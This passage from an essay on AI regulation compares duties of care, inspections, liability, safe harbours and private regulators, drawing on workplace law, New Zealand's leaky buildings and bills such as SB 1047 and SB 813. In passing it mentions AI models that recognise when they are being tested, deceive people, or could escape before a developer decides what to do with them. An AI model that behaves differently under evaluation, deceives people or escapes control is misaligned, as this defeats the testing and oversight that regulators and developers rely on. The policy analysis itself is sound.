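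Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a London museum whose cooling system had contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors had to prove only that the museum had exposed the public to a risk, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria or fallen ill. The Act also requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar law for AI would let a regulator prosecute a developer that protected its model weights badly. The developer would have to justify its precautions, since it knows its own systems.

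California came close to enacting a duty of care for AI with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have made "reasonable" clearer by having courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed risks.

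Earlier versions of the bill let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for any violation. Amendments in August 2024 limited those penalties to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order a company to stop a violation.

Suppose an inspector had found a frontier model's weights on a poorly protected server. The state could have sought a penalty immediately under the earlier wording, but under the amended wording it would have had to show an imminent threat, which is difficult when nobody knows whether a thief has noticed the server. The company could have waited for the court order, fixed the fault and paid no penalty, so it would have had little reason to find the fault before an inspector did.

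Anthropic had asked for enforcement before harm occurs to be narrower, arguing that nobody yet knew which practices were best. This is a fair objection to fining a company for a debatable choice of safety test, but it is much less convincing when the company has left a server unprotected, which any security expert would condemn.

The idea returned in Congress in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, names the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would have required developers of the most capable models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would have let the government block a model, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

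Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That power would let the government act on the duty before an accident. As in British workplace law, the burden of proof would fall on the company. But unless unconvincing proof could lead to a fine or an order, the secretary would have little more than a right to ask questions.

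The senators published no text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill before the November election.

### Evidence from buildings, factories and workplaces

New Zealand's leaky buildings are the best-known failure of a performance standard. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code based on results. Outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could choose how. Many chose plaster-like cladding with no gap behind it for water to drain away, and from the late 1990s they often fixed it to untreated timber. Water got in and rotted the frames. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen,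 2012) cites an estimate that the problem created a liability of NZ$11.3 billion, about 6% of the country's annual output.

The political scientist Peter May studied the affair in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) and emphasised that the new system gave builders more freedom without making anyone clearly answerable for the results. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), he found similar gaps in accountability in fire, food and nuclear safety, and warned that they can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture.

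Others put more of the blame on how the authorities ran the system. According to Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, local authorities had only weak ways of passing on what they learned, and insurance and tort law did a poor job of identifying and pricing the main causes of the leaks. Zuccollo and Hensen dispute the usual conclusion that the performance-based law itself was the failure. The case can't settle the argument, because New Zealand changed its rules, building methods and inspection system within a few years of one another.

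For AI, the most relevant problem is the delay between approval and failure. An official who approved a wall could not see that it would rot five years later. Similarly, an inspector who approves a developer's security may not learn for years that spies had already copied the weights. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on New Zealand's building controls, argues against just going back to the old institutions, which were too conservative to allow much innovation. It calls for new ones that can pool knowledge and decide on technologies whose performance nobody can fully measure in advance. This should be easier with AI than with houses, since a single regulator could watch a handful of frontier developers, whereas New Zealand had thousands of builders and dozens of local authorities. But an AI developer's mistake could do much wider damage than a builder's, which affects one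 house at a time.

Management-based rules have a better record. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere. Factories subject to the laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. Massachusetts, one of the 14 states, did not require factories to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that linked safety-planning rules for juice producers to fewer illnesses.

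The pollution figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, so they share its weaknesses, including missing data from plants that drop below the reporting threshold. Stricter monitoring can raise reported pollution if companies that used to understate their releases start reporting them accurately. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* concludes that the effect depends on whether regulators can verify the reports.

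Bennear's result applies only partly to AI. A factory that studies its waste often finds it has been throwing away chemicals it paid for, so planning can save it money. A developer that studies its security usually finds something it needs to spend money on, so it may be slower to act. The study therefore gives good reason to expect that planning will uncover cheap improvements, but weaker reason to expect that companies will make expensive ones.

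The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency randomly chose to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that it did not inspect. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and injury costs fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove companies out of business.

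The agency chose the inspected companies at random, but the researchers did not have the list from which it drew them and had to build the comparison group by matching. The Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the study's evidence as "moderate". The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes as targeting the most hazardous workplaces outside construction. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) used the programme's random assignment of some inspections to estimate that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. This similar result makes the California finding more credible.

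By contrast, extra hours of Coast Guard inspections on tank ships had no clear effect on spills. One possible reason is that workplace inspectors can impose a fine on the first visit, while the Coast Guard usually let a first violation pass.

The workplace results are most relevant to AI precautions that an inspector can see. Checking who has access to a server is much like checking whether a saw has a guard, and a surprise visit would make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand. Inspecting a model for a tendency to deceive people is much harder. Researchers also could not repeat the experiment with frontier developers. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, but a regulator would hope to see no AI catastrophes at all, and five or ten companies are too few to compare.

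## Whether it is fair to punish risk without harm

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a safety test even if the company's model would never have hurt anyone, and the company can object that it is being punished for an accident that did not happen. Companies that obey the rule can object too, because it burdens them whether or not their models are dangerous. In the earlier example of a pre-release test, officials held back 95 safe models along with 40 dangerous ones, although the developers of the 95 had done nothing wrong.

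Punishing a company that has done no harm is hardest to defend when the company understood the risk better than the regulator did. Suppose an engineer skips a mandatory deletion test because her model cannot delete files. She took no risk and hurt nobody, but her company has still broken the law. Any rule written for a whole class of models will apply to some cases like hers.

### The objection from Andreessen Horowitz

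The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the law to target harmful uses of AI instead of its development. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls regulating development "a weak proxy for preventing harm". It compares the idea to *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The firm argues that governments should prevent fraud by prosecuting fraudsters, not by making every toolmaker assess whether a fraudster might use their tool. a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* adds that development rules are easy to evade. If so, they are unfair as well as ineffective, because they will burden only honest companies.

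The firm invests in AI companies, which would save money under its proposal. That is a reason to check its argument carefully, but not to dismiss it. The fraud example works because fraud is already a crime and has a culprit whom police can look for. It is much less useful for accidents. The film is a poor comparison because its police punish people for crimes they are predicted to commit, while a company that runs a model without the required monitoring has already broken the rule.

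The firm also weakens its own alternative by suggesting caps on damages, a deadline for victims to sue that runs from a product's release, and a rule that each defendant pays only its own share. Anyone who thinks the law should wait for harm should also want wrongdoers to pay for that harm in full.

### Two careless developers

Suppose two developers release models after their testers have warned that the models delete files. One model wipes a hospital's records. The other wipes the records of a customer who happens to have a backup. If the law penalises only harm, it penalises only the first developer, though both made the same decision with the same information. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, because the blame people receive seems to depend on things they did not control.

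In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. Both try equally hard to kill, but Dee hits and Dum misses. Courts would punish Dee far more severely, and Lewis could find no ordinary purpose of punishment that explains the difference. The men are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and the law can't deter success separately from attempts because a gunman doesn't separately choose whether to hit.

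One possible explanation is that success is evidence of a more determined attempt. Lewis considered this evidence far too unreliable. He argued that even if older criminals tended to be more determined than young ones, it would be unjust to sentence people by age. The equivalent argument for AI is that an accident is evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and careless developers have a 3% chance of causing an accident while careful ones have a 1% chance. Then 75% of the developers that cause accidents are careless, but a clean record is almost no evidence of care, because 49% of the developers that cause none are careless too.

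Lewis then offered a better defence of existing practice. In his thought experiment, a court makes everyone who attempts murder draw straws, with the same chance of death that the criminal imposed on the victim. Someone whose shot had an 80% chance of killing would draw from eight short straws and two long ones. The court could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, or let the original crime serve as its own re-enactment, so that the criminal loses if the victim dies. Courts already do roughly this. On this view, Dee and Dum get the same sentence, which is exposure to the risk they imposed, and Dee loses the draw because Dee's victim died. The court never has to work out how large the risk was. Lewis thought this was the best justification available, but he still suspected that the practice was unjust, though he could not explain why.

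Relying on liability alone is a worse lottery than Lewis's, because even the winner of his serves a short sentence, whereas a developer whose risky conduct happens to cause no harm pays nothing. The developer's stakes also match the victims' only if the developer can pay for the harm, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

### Why results might still matter

Some philosophers think results change what a person owes. Bernard Williams observed in *Moral Luck* (1981) that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something a bystander does not, and that we would think less of a driver who shrugged it off. Tony Honoré argued in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) that people take credit for good results they did not fully control, so it is fair for them to bear the bad ones. By this reasoning, a developer that keeps the profit when a barely tested model happens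 to succeed should also pay when the model happens to fail. Lewis himself noted that Dee and Dum both violate the right not to be endangered, but Dee also violates the right not to be harmed.

These are good reasons to make the first developer compensate the hospital, since somebody has to bear the loss. They may also justify a heavier fine, but they don't justify leaving the lucky developer unpunished, because it endangered people too.

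### Attempts and endangerment

Criminal law already punishes failed attempts, but an attempt normally requires an intention to do harm, and a developer that skips its tests has no such intention. In most American states, a reckless driver who kills someone may be guilty of manslaughter, but one who narrowly misses is not guilty of attempted manslaughter. Legislatures fill this gap with endangerment offences. As Cahill explains in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, they may write one general offence, list particular kinds of dangerous conduct or, commonly, do both. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, makes it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. According to *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011), penal codes contain many such offences.

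The victim need not have been near the danger. Parker, an English defendant who had started a fire, argued unsuccessfully that he had not endangered his neighbours' lives because they turned out not to be at home.

*Criminalizing Endangerment* (Duff, 2005) distinguishes attacks, which are aimed at a victim and show hostility, from endangerment, which can show indifference. In a reply to Marcelo Ferrante, Duff explains that this indifference lies in what people do, not in what they feel, which makes the idea easier to apply to a company. A company that releases a model over its testers' written objections is indifferent in this sense.

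In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan go further, arguing that results make no difference to what a wrongdoer deserves, so Dee and Dum should get the same sentence. But they also argue that people deserve punishment only once they have unleashed a risk they can no longer stop. Someone who buys a gun and lies in wait does not yet deserve punishment, because he could still go home. Applied to AI, this view would justify punishing a developer that recklessly publishes a dangerous model's weights, but not one that trains the same model on an isolated server and could still delete it. Punishing reckless training would require a further argument, perhaps that the model could escape or be stolen before the developer decides what to do with it.

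Recklessness usually requires that the person knew of the risk, so a developer that never looks for dangers has an excuse. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" when society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A duty to test removes the excuse, because a developer that releases a model after a bad test result knows of the risk.

None of this applies to the engineer who was right to skip the test, because she was not reckless. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, offer a different reason for holding people like her responsible. They argue that writers on the "harm principle", the idea that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, have conflated two principles. One allows the state to punish conduct that is itself harmful, while the other allows it to make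 regulations that prevent harm overall and to punish people who break them. Under the second principle, Duff and Marshall would make a breach criminal only if it is wrongful, but it would not have to cause harm.

The engineer's breach may be wrongful because nobody else can check her judgement. Most developers that skip a test believe their models are safe, and a regulator that excused every developer who sincerely believed this could hardly enforce the rule. This argument justifies a modest penalty at most. A well-written rule would also let her apply for an exemption.

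### Whether being put at risk is a wrong

If exposure to risk is itself a harm, the lucky developer has already harmed people. Finkelstein (2003) defends this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* by appealing to people's desire not to be at risk. John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. Someone who hides traps in a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never learn about the traps.

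Bowen (2022) tests both views in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* with a case in which a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate and the gun does not fire. Bowen argues that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid the harm, so a risk that never results in that harm leaves them no worse off. It is also hard to say what option the sleeper lost. A baby has no autonomy to lose, yet playing roulette with a baby is plainly wrong. Bowen concludes that risk matters morally, but not because it is a harm.

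Philosophers also disagree about whose judgement of the probability counts. Thomas Rowe imagines a gun that a lottery machine may or may not set off, and a perfect predictor who knows that it will not fire. A guardian of the victim's interests who heard this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe argues that the risk can't have been harmful. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the probability that matters is the one an ideal reasoner would assign knowing all the relevant facts. On this view, if even that reasoner could not rule out a shot, the risk was real and left the victim worse off. With AI, nobody is close to knowing all the relevant facts, so a court would struggle to say how badly a developer had wronged anybody.

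Whether risk counts as harm matters most for private lawsuits. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) challenges the rule that nobody can sue for negligence without proof of actual harm, while Scheuerman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, argues against liability for merely exposing someone to risk. If everyone a model endangered could claim damages, millions of people might sue over an accident that never happened. A regulator's fine does not raise this problem, and it does not depend on calling risk a harm, because endangering someone can wrong them even if the risk itself does not harm them.

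A right against every risk would forbid driving, however, so there must be some way to separate acceptable risks from wrongful ones. One factor is whether the people at risk consented. The hospital agreed to use the maintenance tool, but its patients did not. Another is whether the benefits are shared. Drivers endanger one another about equally, and nearly everyone gains from the roads. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), George Fletcher argued that people should pay for the harm they cause when they impose much greater risks than they face in return, as a pilot does on people on the ground. A frontier developer resembles the pilot. More than a billion people benefit from using AI, but asking a chatbot for a recipe is hardly agreeing to a chance of catastrophe.

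Individual rights can also fail to account for a danger that is spread thinly across many people. Suppose an AI release gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. Each person has only a slight complaint, since the risk is about the same as that of a 250-mile drive. But a regulator can consider the total expected toll, which is 300 deaths.

### Who ends up paying

In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski (2006) compare penalties for risky acts with penalties for harm when offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average penalty. In their simplest model, both deter equally well, but penalties for acts are smaller and fall on more people.

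Suppose each of 1,000 firms can skip a security check. Skipping it creates a 2% chance of a $50 million loss, so the expected harm is $1 million per firm. The check costs 800 of the firms less than $1 million and the other 200 more. Assume that the state catches every offender and that every firm can pay.

| | Penalty for harm | Act-based sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of penalty | $50 million | $1 million |
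| Firms that still skip the check | 200 | 200 |
| Firms that pay | About 4 | 200 |
| Firms that pay without causing harm | 0 | About 196 |
| Total paid | About $200 million | $200 million |

The 196 firms that skipped the check but hurt nobody can complain about being fined under the act-based sanction. If the law penalizes only harm, the four firms that caused it can complain that they each paid $50 million for a decision the other 196 made for free. The small, certain fine seems fairer because it treats the same decision in the same way. But it also gives officials more chances to make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly fault 1% of the 800 firms that did the check, eight innocent firms pay $1 million each. And if the penalty were a criminal conviction, the act-based sanction would leave 200 firms with a criminal record, rather than four.

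### Criminal punishment and civil duties

A court that convicts someone declares that they deserve blame, so it matters a great deal whether they were reckless. The arguments about moral luck and unleashed risks mainly concern this kind of punishment, especially of individuals who might go to prison. They have much less force against a civil duty on a large company to test a model or encrypt its weights, because imposing that duty doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. Hotel owners have to install sprinklers however unlikely a fire is, and few people think this insults careful owners.

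Some objections do apply to civil duties. One is cost, and a16z is right that audits burden start-ups more heavily. This is a fair objection to a rule for all developers, but a weak one to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers. A limit on development, such as the one in SB 27, needs a stronger justification than a testing duty because it holds back companies whose models may all be safe. A very large civil fine can also amount to punishment, so it is reasonable that the European Commission must show an intentional or negligent breach before it fines a developer.

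### Injuries that are not accidents

Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, makes the opposite criticism, that risk regulation is too accepting of the technology. Rules for managing a system's risks usually assume that people will use the system. An agency that has to assess its facial recognition software, for example, will probably measure how often the software misidentifies people, because it can count those errors. But removing every error would give the agency a better tool for tracking everyone who walks through the city. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for this habit of fixing a system without asking whether anyone should use it.

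Injuries to dignity, privacy and equality are hard to count, so risk assessments tend to neglect them. SB 53 likewise leaves them out of its definition of catastrophe, which is based on deaths, serious injuries and dollar losses. Kaminski also found it strange that the draft EU AI Act required independent assessment of many systems that threatened physical safety but let the makers of most systems that threatened fundamental rights certify their own.

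She wants regulators to consider bans, such as one on hiring software that claims to read an applicant's personality, and licences they can withdraw when harm appears. She would keep liability alongside these rules, because risk regulation rarely compensates anyone and lawsuits can uncover facts that regulators missed.

Her criticism is somewhat weaker in Europe now that the final AI Act bans several uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It still applies to the American frontier laws, which are about catastrophes. Liability alone would not do much better, since someone tracked by camera across a city may have no financial loss to prove. The objection that the law punishes people for harmless risks also largely fails against a ban on mass tracking, because if the tracking itself violates people's rights, the harm begins as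 soon as the tracking does.

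## Using conduct rules and liability together

A company that breaks a conduct rule and then causes an accident may owe both a fine and damages. The rule can also change the lawsuit, because the court has to decide how much it matters that the company broke or obeyed it. Suppose the law had required the developer of the hospital's model to run a deletion test of 10,000 maintenance jobs before release. Whether the developer obeyed could decide the hospital's case or make little difference, depending on the state and the wording of the law.

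### What a conduct rule does to a lawsuit

In most American states, breaking a safety law without a good excuse counts as negligence in itself (negligence *per se*). If the developer skipped the test, the hospital would not have to argue about what a careful developer does. It would still have to prove that the missing test caused its loss, and that legislators meant the law to prevent losses of that kind. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case of 1874, a shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and the sea washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the claimant lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. A breach of SB 53 might not help the hospital either, since that law is about catastrophes.

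If the developer ran the test and passed, a court will usually treat this as evidence of care but not as proof. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen wrote in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987) that no court at the time accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence to negligence. The hospital could still argue that a careful developer would have done more than the law required.

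Legislators can change this by making compliance a full defence. A bill in the Utah Legislature (2026), which is not specific to AI, would create a defence for conduct that a government body authorised or required. The Better Utah Institute says the defence would not apply in product liability suits, or to anyone who obtained the authorisation by fraud.

Congress can also override state claims, which lawyers call pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst inside a heart patient, and the Supreme Court held that he could not sue under state law over its design because the FDA had approved the device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue over a drug's warnings, although the FDA had approved those too. The medical device statute expressly overrode state requirements and the drug statute did not, so whether a federal AI law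 blocked state claims would depend heavily on its exact wording.

The hospital's accident can show how each approach changes what the developer does. Suppose the deletion test costs $2 million and keeping hidden copies of deleted files costs another $2 million. A developer that does neither has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The test cuts the chance to 5%, and adding the copies cuts it to 1%.

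Assume that a court always blames a developer that skipped the test and never blames one that took both precautions. If the developer only ran the test, the chance that a court finds it negligent is 80% where compliance counts for nothing and 50% where it counts as evidence of care. If a federal rule bars every lawsuit, the developer has only the regulator to fear, which catches one skipped test in ten and fines the company $10 million. The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars. The second column adds the precautions to the expected harm, and the others show what the developer itself expects to pay:

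| What the developer does | Cost to society | Breach proves negligence; compliance counts for nothing | Compliance is evidence of care | Compliance is a full defence | Federal rule bars all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Runs the test | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Runs the test and keeps copies | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer keeps copies in the first two cases, runs only the test when compliance is a full defence, and does nothing when federal law bars all claims. Even partial evidence can have the same effect as a full defence if juries give it enough weight. Keeping the copies is worth the $2 million cost to the developer only if the chance of being found negligent without them is above 40%.

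Pre-emption is less drastic in practice than in the last column. *Riegel* left patients free to sue a manufacturer that had broken the federal rules. If the hospital could do the same, skipping the test would again cost the developer $10 million, and pre-emption would work much like a full defence. Neither pre-emption nor a full defence does any harm if the rule already requires every precaution worth taking. But to write such a rule, the regulator would have to know about the hidden copies, and part of the appeal of liability was that the developer could think of them on its own.

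### Why a rule might need liability behind it

In Shavell's model, combining conduct rules with liability helps because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay for the harm they cause. Later economists looked for other reasons to combine the two.

Kolstad and his co-authors start from uncertainty about what a court will demand. In their model, a company under negligence law always gets sued and can always pay, but it doesn't know the legal standard until after an accident. If it spends *x* on care, it expects to pay

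*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*) × *R*(*x*)

where *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected harm, and *R* is the chance that the court's standard turns out to be higher than *x*. More care saves the company money in two ways: it reduces the harm, and it makes a negligence finding less likely.

Suppose the right amount to spend on care is $30 million. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, and $10 million of expected harm remains. Courts demand $30 million on average, but the amount they demand in any one case is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range around that figure.

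| Possible legal standards | What one more dollar of care saves a company already spending $30 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million to $35 million | $1.50 | Too much care |
| $10 million to $50 million | $0.75 | Too little care |
| $20 million to $50 million, because a conduct rule requires at least $20 million | $1.00 | The right amount |

In the first row, the extra dollar of care saves the company 50 cents in harm, because it has an even chance of having to pay for that harm. It saves another dollar by making a negligence finding less likely. With a wide range of possible standards, a little more care hardly changes the chance of a negligence finding, so the second saving shrinks to 25 cents. The conduct rule in the last row helps by ruling out the most lenient standards.

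The best minimum in this example is $20 million, below the $30 million that society wants companies to spend. A minimum of $30 million would lead them to spend too much, because they would worry that a court might demand still more. Kolstad and colleagues prove more generally that a rule used alongside negligence should normally require less than the ideal level of care. But this works only if courts treat the rule as a minimum. If compliance were a full defence, companies would spend only $20 million.

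In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the proof and showed that mild extra assumptions close it. The company should consider the harm it expects in the cases where a court finds it liable, which may differ from the average harm. Schmitz (2000) raised a more serious objection in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. A regulator in this model who knows that $30 million is the right amount could simply require it, so the model can't explain why anyone would want liability as well. The model is still useful for AI, where nobody yet knows what courts will demand. A modest minimum should help most in the early years, but it might push companies into too much care once courts have settled the standard.

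Schmitz's own explanation for why using both tools can help is that some companies are richer than others. He assumes strict liability, a single minimum standard for everyone, and courts that raise damages to make up for victims who never sue, so that if half of them sue, each receives double. If every company has the same wealth, using both tools is never better than using the better one alone. The rule is better up to a certain level of wealth, and liability is better beyond that. If wealth varies and enough companies are poor, using both is better than using either alone, because the rule controls the poor companies while liability makes the richer and more dangerous ones do more than the rule requires.

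The advantage of using both together disappears if the law can set a different standard for each level of wealth. Poor companies should then face the conduct rule and rich ones only liability. American frontier AI laws do nearly the opposite by putting the heaviest duties on the richest companies. This can be sensible if the harm a company could do grows faster than its wealth. Schmitz assumes that it does not, but such growth is plausible for frontier developers.

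*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine conduct rules with liability. Money can't fully compensate someone for death or serious injury, and when victims can also affect their exposure to the danger, negligence liability alone gives poor results.

### Two answers from the same economists

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, built a model for AI. In it, a developer decides how novel to make its algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful but has less predictable effects on everyone else. The developer can first try the algorithm on a small group, which reveals the harm exactly, and then decide whether to release it widely.

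Requiring official approval for release is not enough in this model, because developers still design algorithms that are too risky. Unlimited liability solves the whole problem. Liability capped at the developer's revenue still works once a trial has revealed the harm, because the developer makes no profit from a release whose harm exceeds its revenue. But the cap makes the developer too willing to skip the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining liability with mandatory testing, which comes close to the ideal even with the cap. The only drawback is that developers have to test some algorithms that were safe enough to release at once.

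The revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. In the new model, developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and a trial leaves some doubt about the harm. Suppose a release would earn $50 million, and the public sees a 10% chance of $1 billion in harm while the developer sees a 1% chance. The public expects a loss of $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million in damages, so it releases the algorithm even though it is fully liable. The state could correct for this with a tax if it knew what each developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. The best policy in this model is mandatory testing followed by official approval.

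The change shows how much the case for liability depends on what a test reveals. Evidence that some AI models recognise tests makes the later assumption more realistic. But the revised model uses society's beliefs to evaluate every policy, so it can't show what is lost when the optimists are right. It also starts with an algorithm that already exists, so it leaves out the earlier finding that approval alone lets developers choose designs that are too risky.

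The 2026 version cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April, as a real example of testing on a limited group. Anthropic did this voluntarily. Based on the paper's model, a less cautious developer would likely choose a larger group or skip the trial.

### Immunity in exchange for good conduct

A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet stated requirements. It makes a conduct rule optional, but companies that don't follow the rule can still face ordinary lawsuits.

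An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said the bodies' standards would be voluntary and public, and a developer that failed to meet them could lose its certificate.

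The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argued that the bill would reward companies for acting early and give them more predictability than litigation does. That predictability would help a small developer that can't risk guessing what a jury will think in five years. Certifiers can also update their standards faster than a legislature can. But a victim of a certified system would have received no compensation, even after proving that the developer had been careless in a way the certifier missed. Certifiers might also have competed for customers by being lenient, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat whom the plants chose and paid.

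A later version of the bill, recorded in Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025), replaced immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A victim could try to rebut that presumption, so this version came closer to treating compliance as strong evidence. The bill stalled in committee in May 2025. Its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, then planned a new version with a different type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

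The legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records an Assembly vote of 67 to 6, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as signed. By then, the bill's emphasis had moved from immunity to verification. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the state will qualify outside organisations to assess whether AI safeguards work as intended. Even without special protection for the developer, a good assessment would be useful evidence of care in court.

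Illinois considered a much broader shield. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million in computing costs to train. It covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have owed nothing for such a disaster unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had:

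- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
- published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments.

It could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

OpenAI supported the bill. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a WIRED report in which several policy experts called it more extreme than bills the company had backed before. After the bill missed a series of committee deadlines, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits.

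The best argument for SB 3444 is that it would have weakened deterrence less than it seems, because damages do little to prevent the worst catastrophes and a published protocol might help. But the shield began at $1 billion, and the largest developers could pay for a disaster of that size many times over. The threat of damages works for such disasters, and the bill would have removed it for any developer that was merely careless. Families of 100 people killed by a developer's carelessness could not have sued, even though the hospital could still have sued over records lost through the same carelessness.

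The bill also required little of developers in return. Each developer would have written its own protocol and been required to follow it only before release. A developer that promised to monitor its model and then failed to do so could have kept its protection unless the failure was reckless. SB 813 at least began with the idea that someone other than the developer would set the standard.

### Private regulators with a public target

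Clark and Hadfield propose "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the results that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators, either businesses or non-profit organisations. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and obey its rules. The government would supervise the regulators and could act against those that failed to deliver the results.

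For the hospital's tool, the government might allow at most one wrongful deletion in 10,000 jobs. One private regulator might require a human to confirm each deletion, and another might require hidden copies. The developer would choose the cheaper method, and the regulators would have a reason to invent better ones. Clark and Hadfield want to attract money and talent that governments lack. They distinguish this from self-regulation because the companies do not choose the goal.

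They discuss two warnings from existing systems that mix public and private control. Credit rating agencies contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, and the United States had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. They are more hopeful about the private certifiers that check medical devices, but those have failed too. A French company, PIP, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while it held a certificate from a German firm.

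A government can correct such failures if it can compare results. If one regulator's clients delete far more files than another's, officials can revoke the first regulator's licence. Officials can't compare results this way for a catastrophe that has never happened, because strict and lenient regulators will both have a perfect record until it does. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

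### When insurers make companies safer

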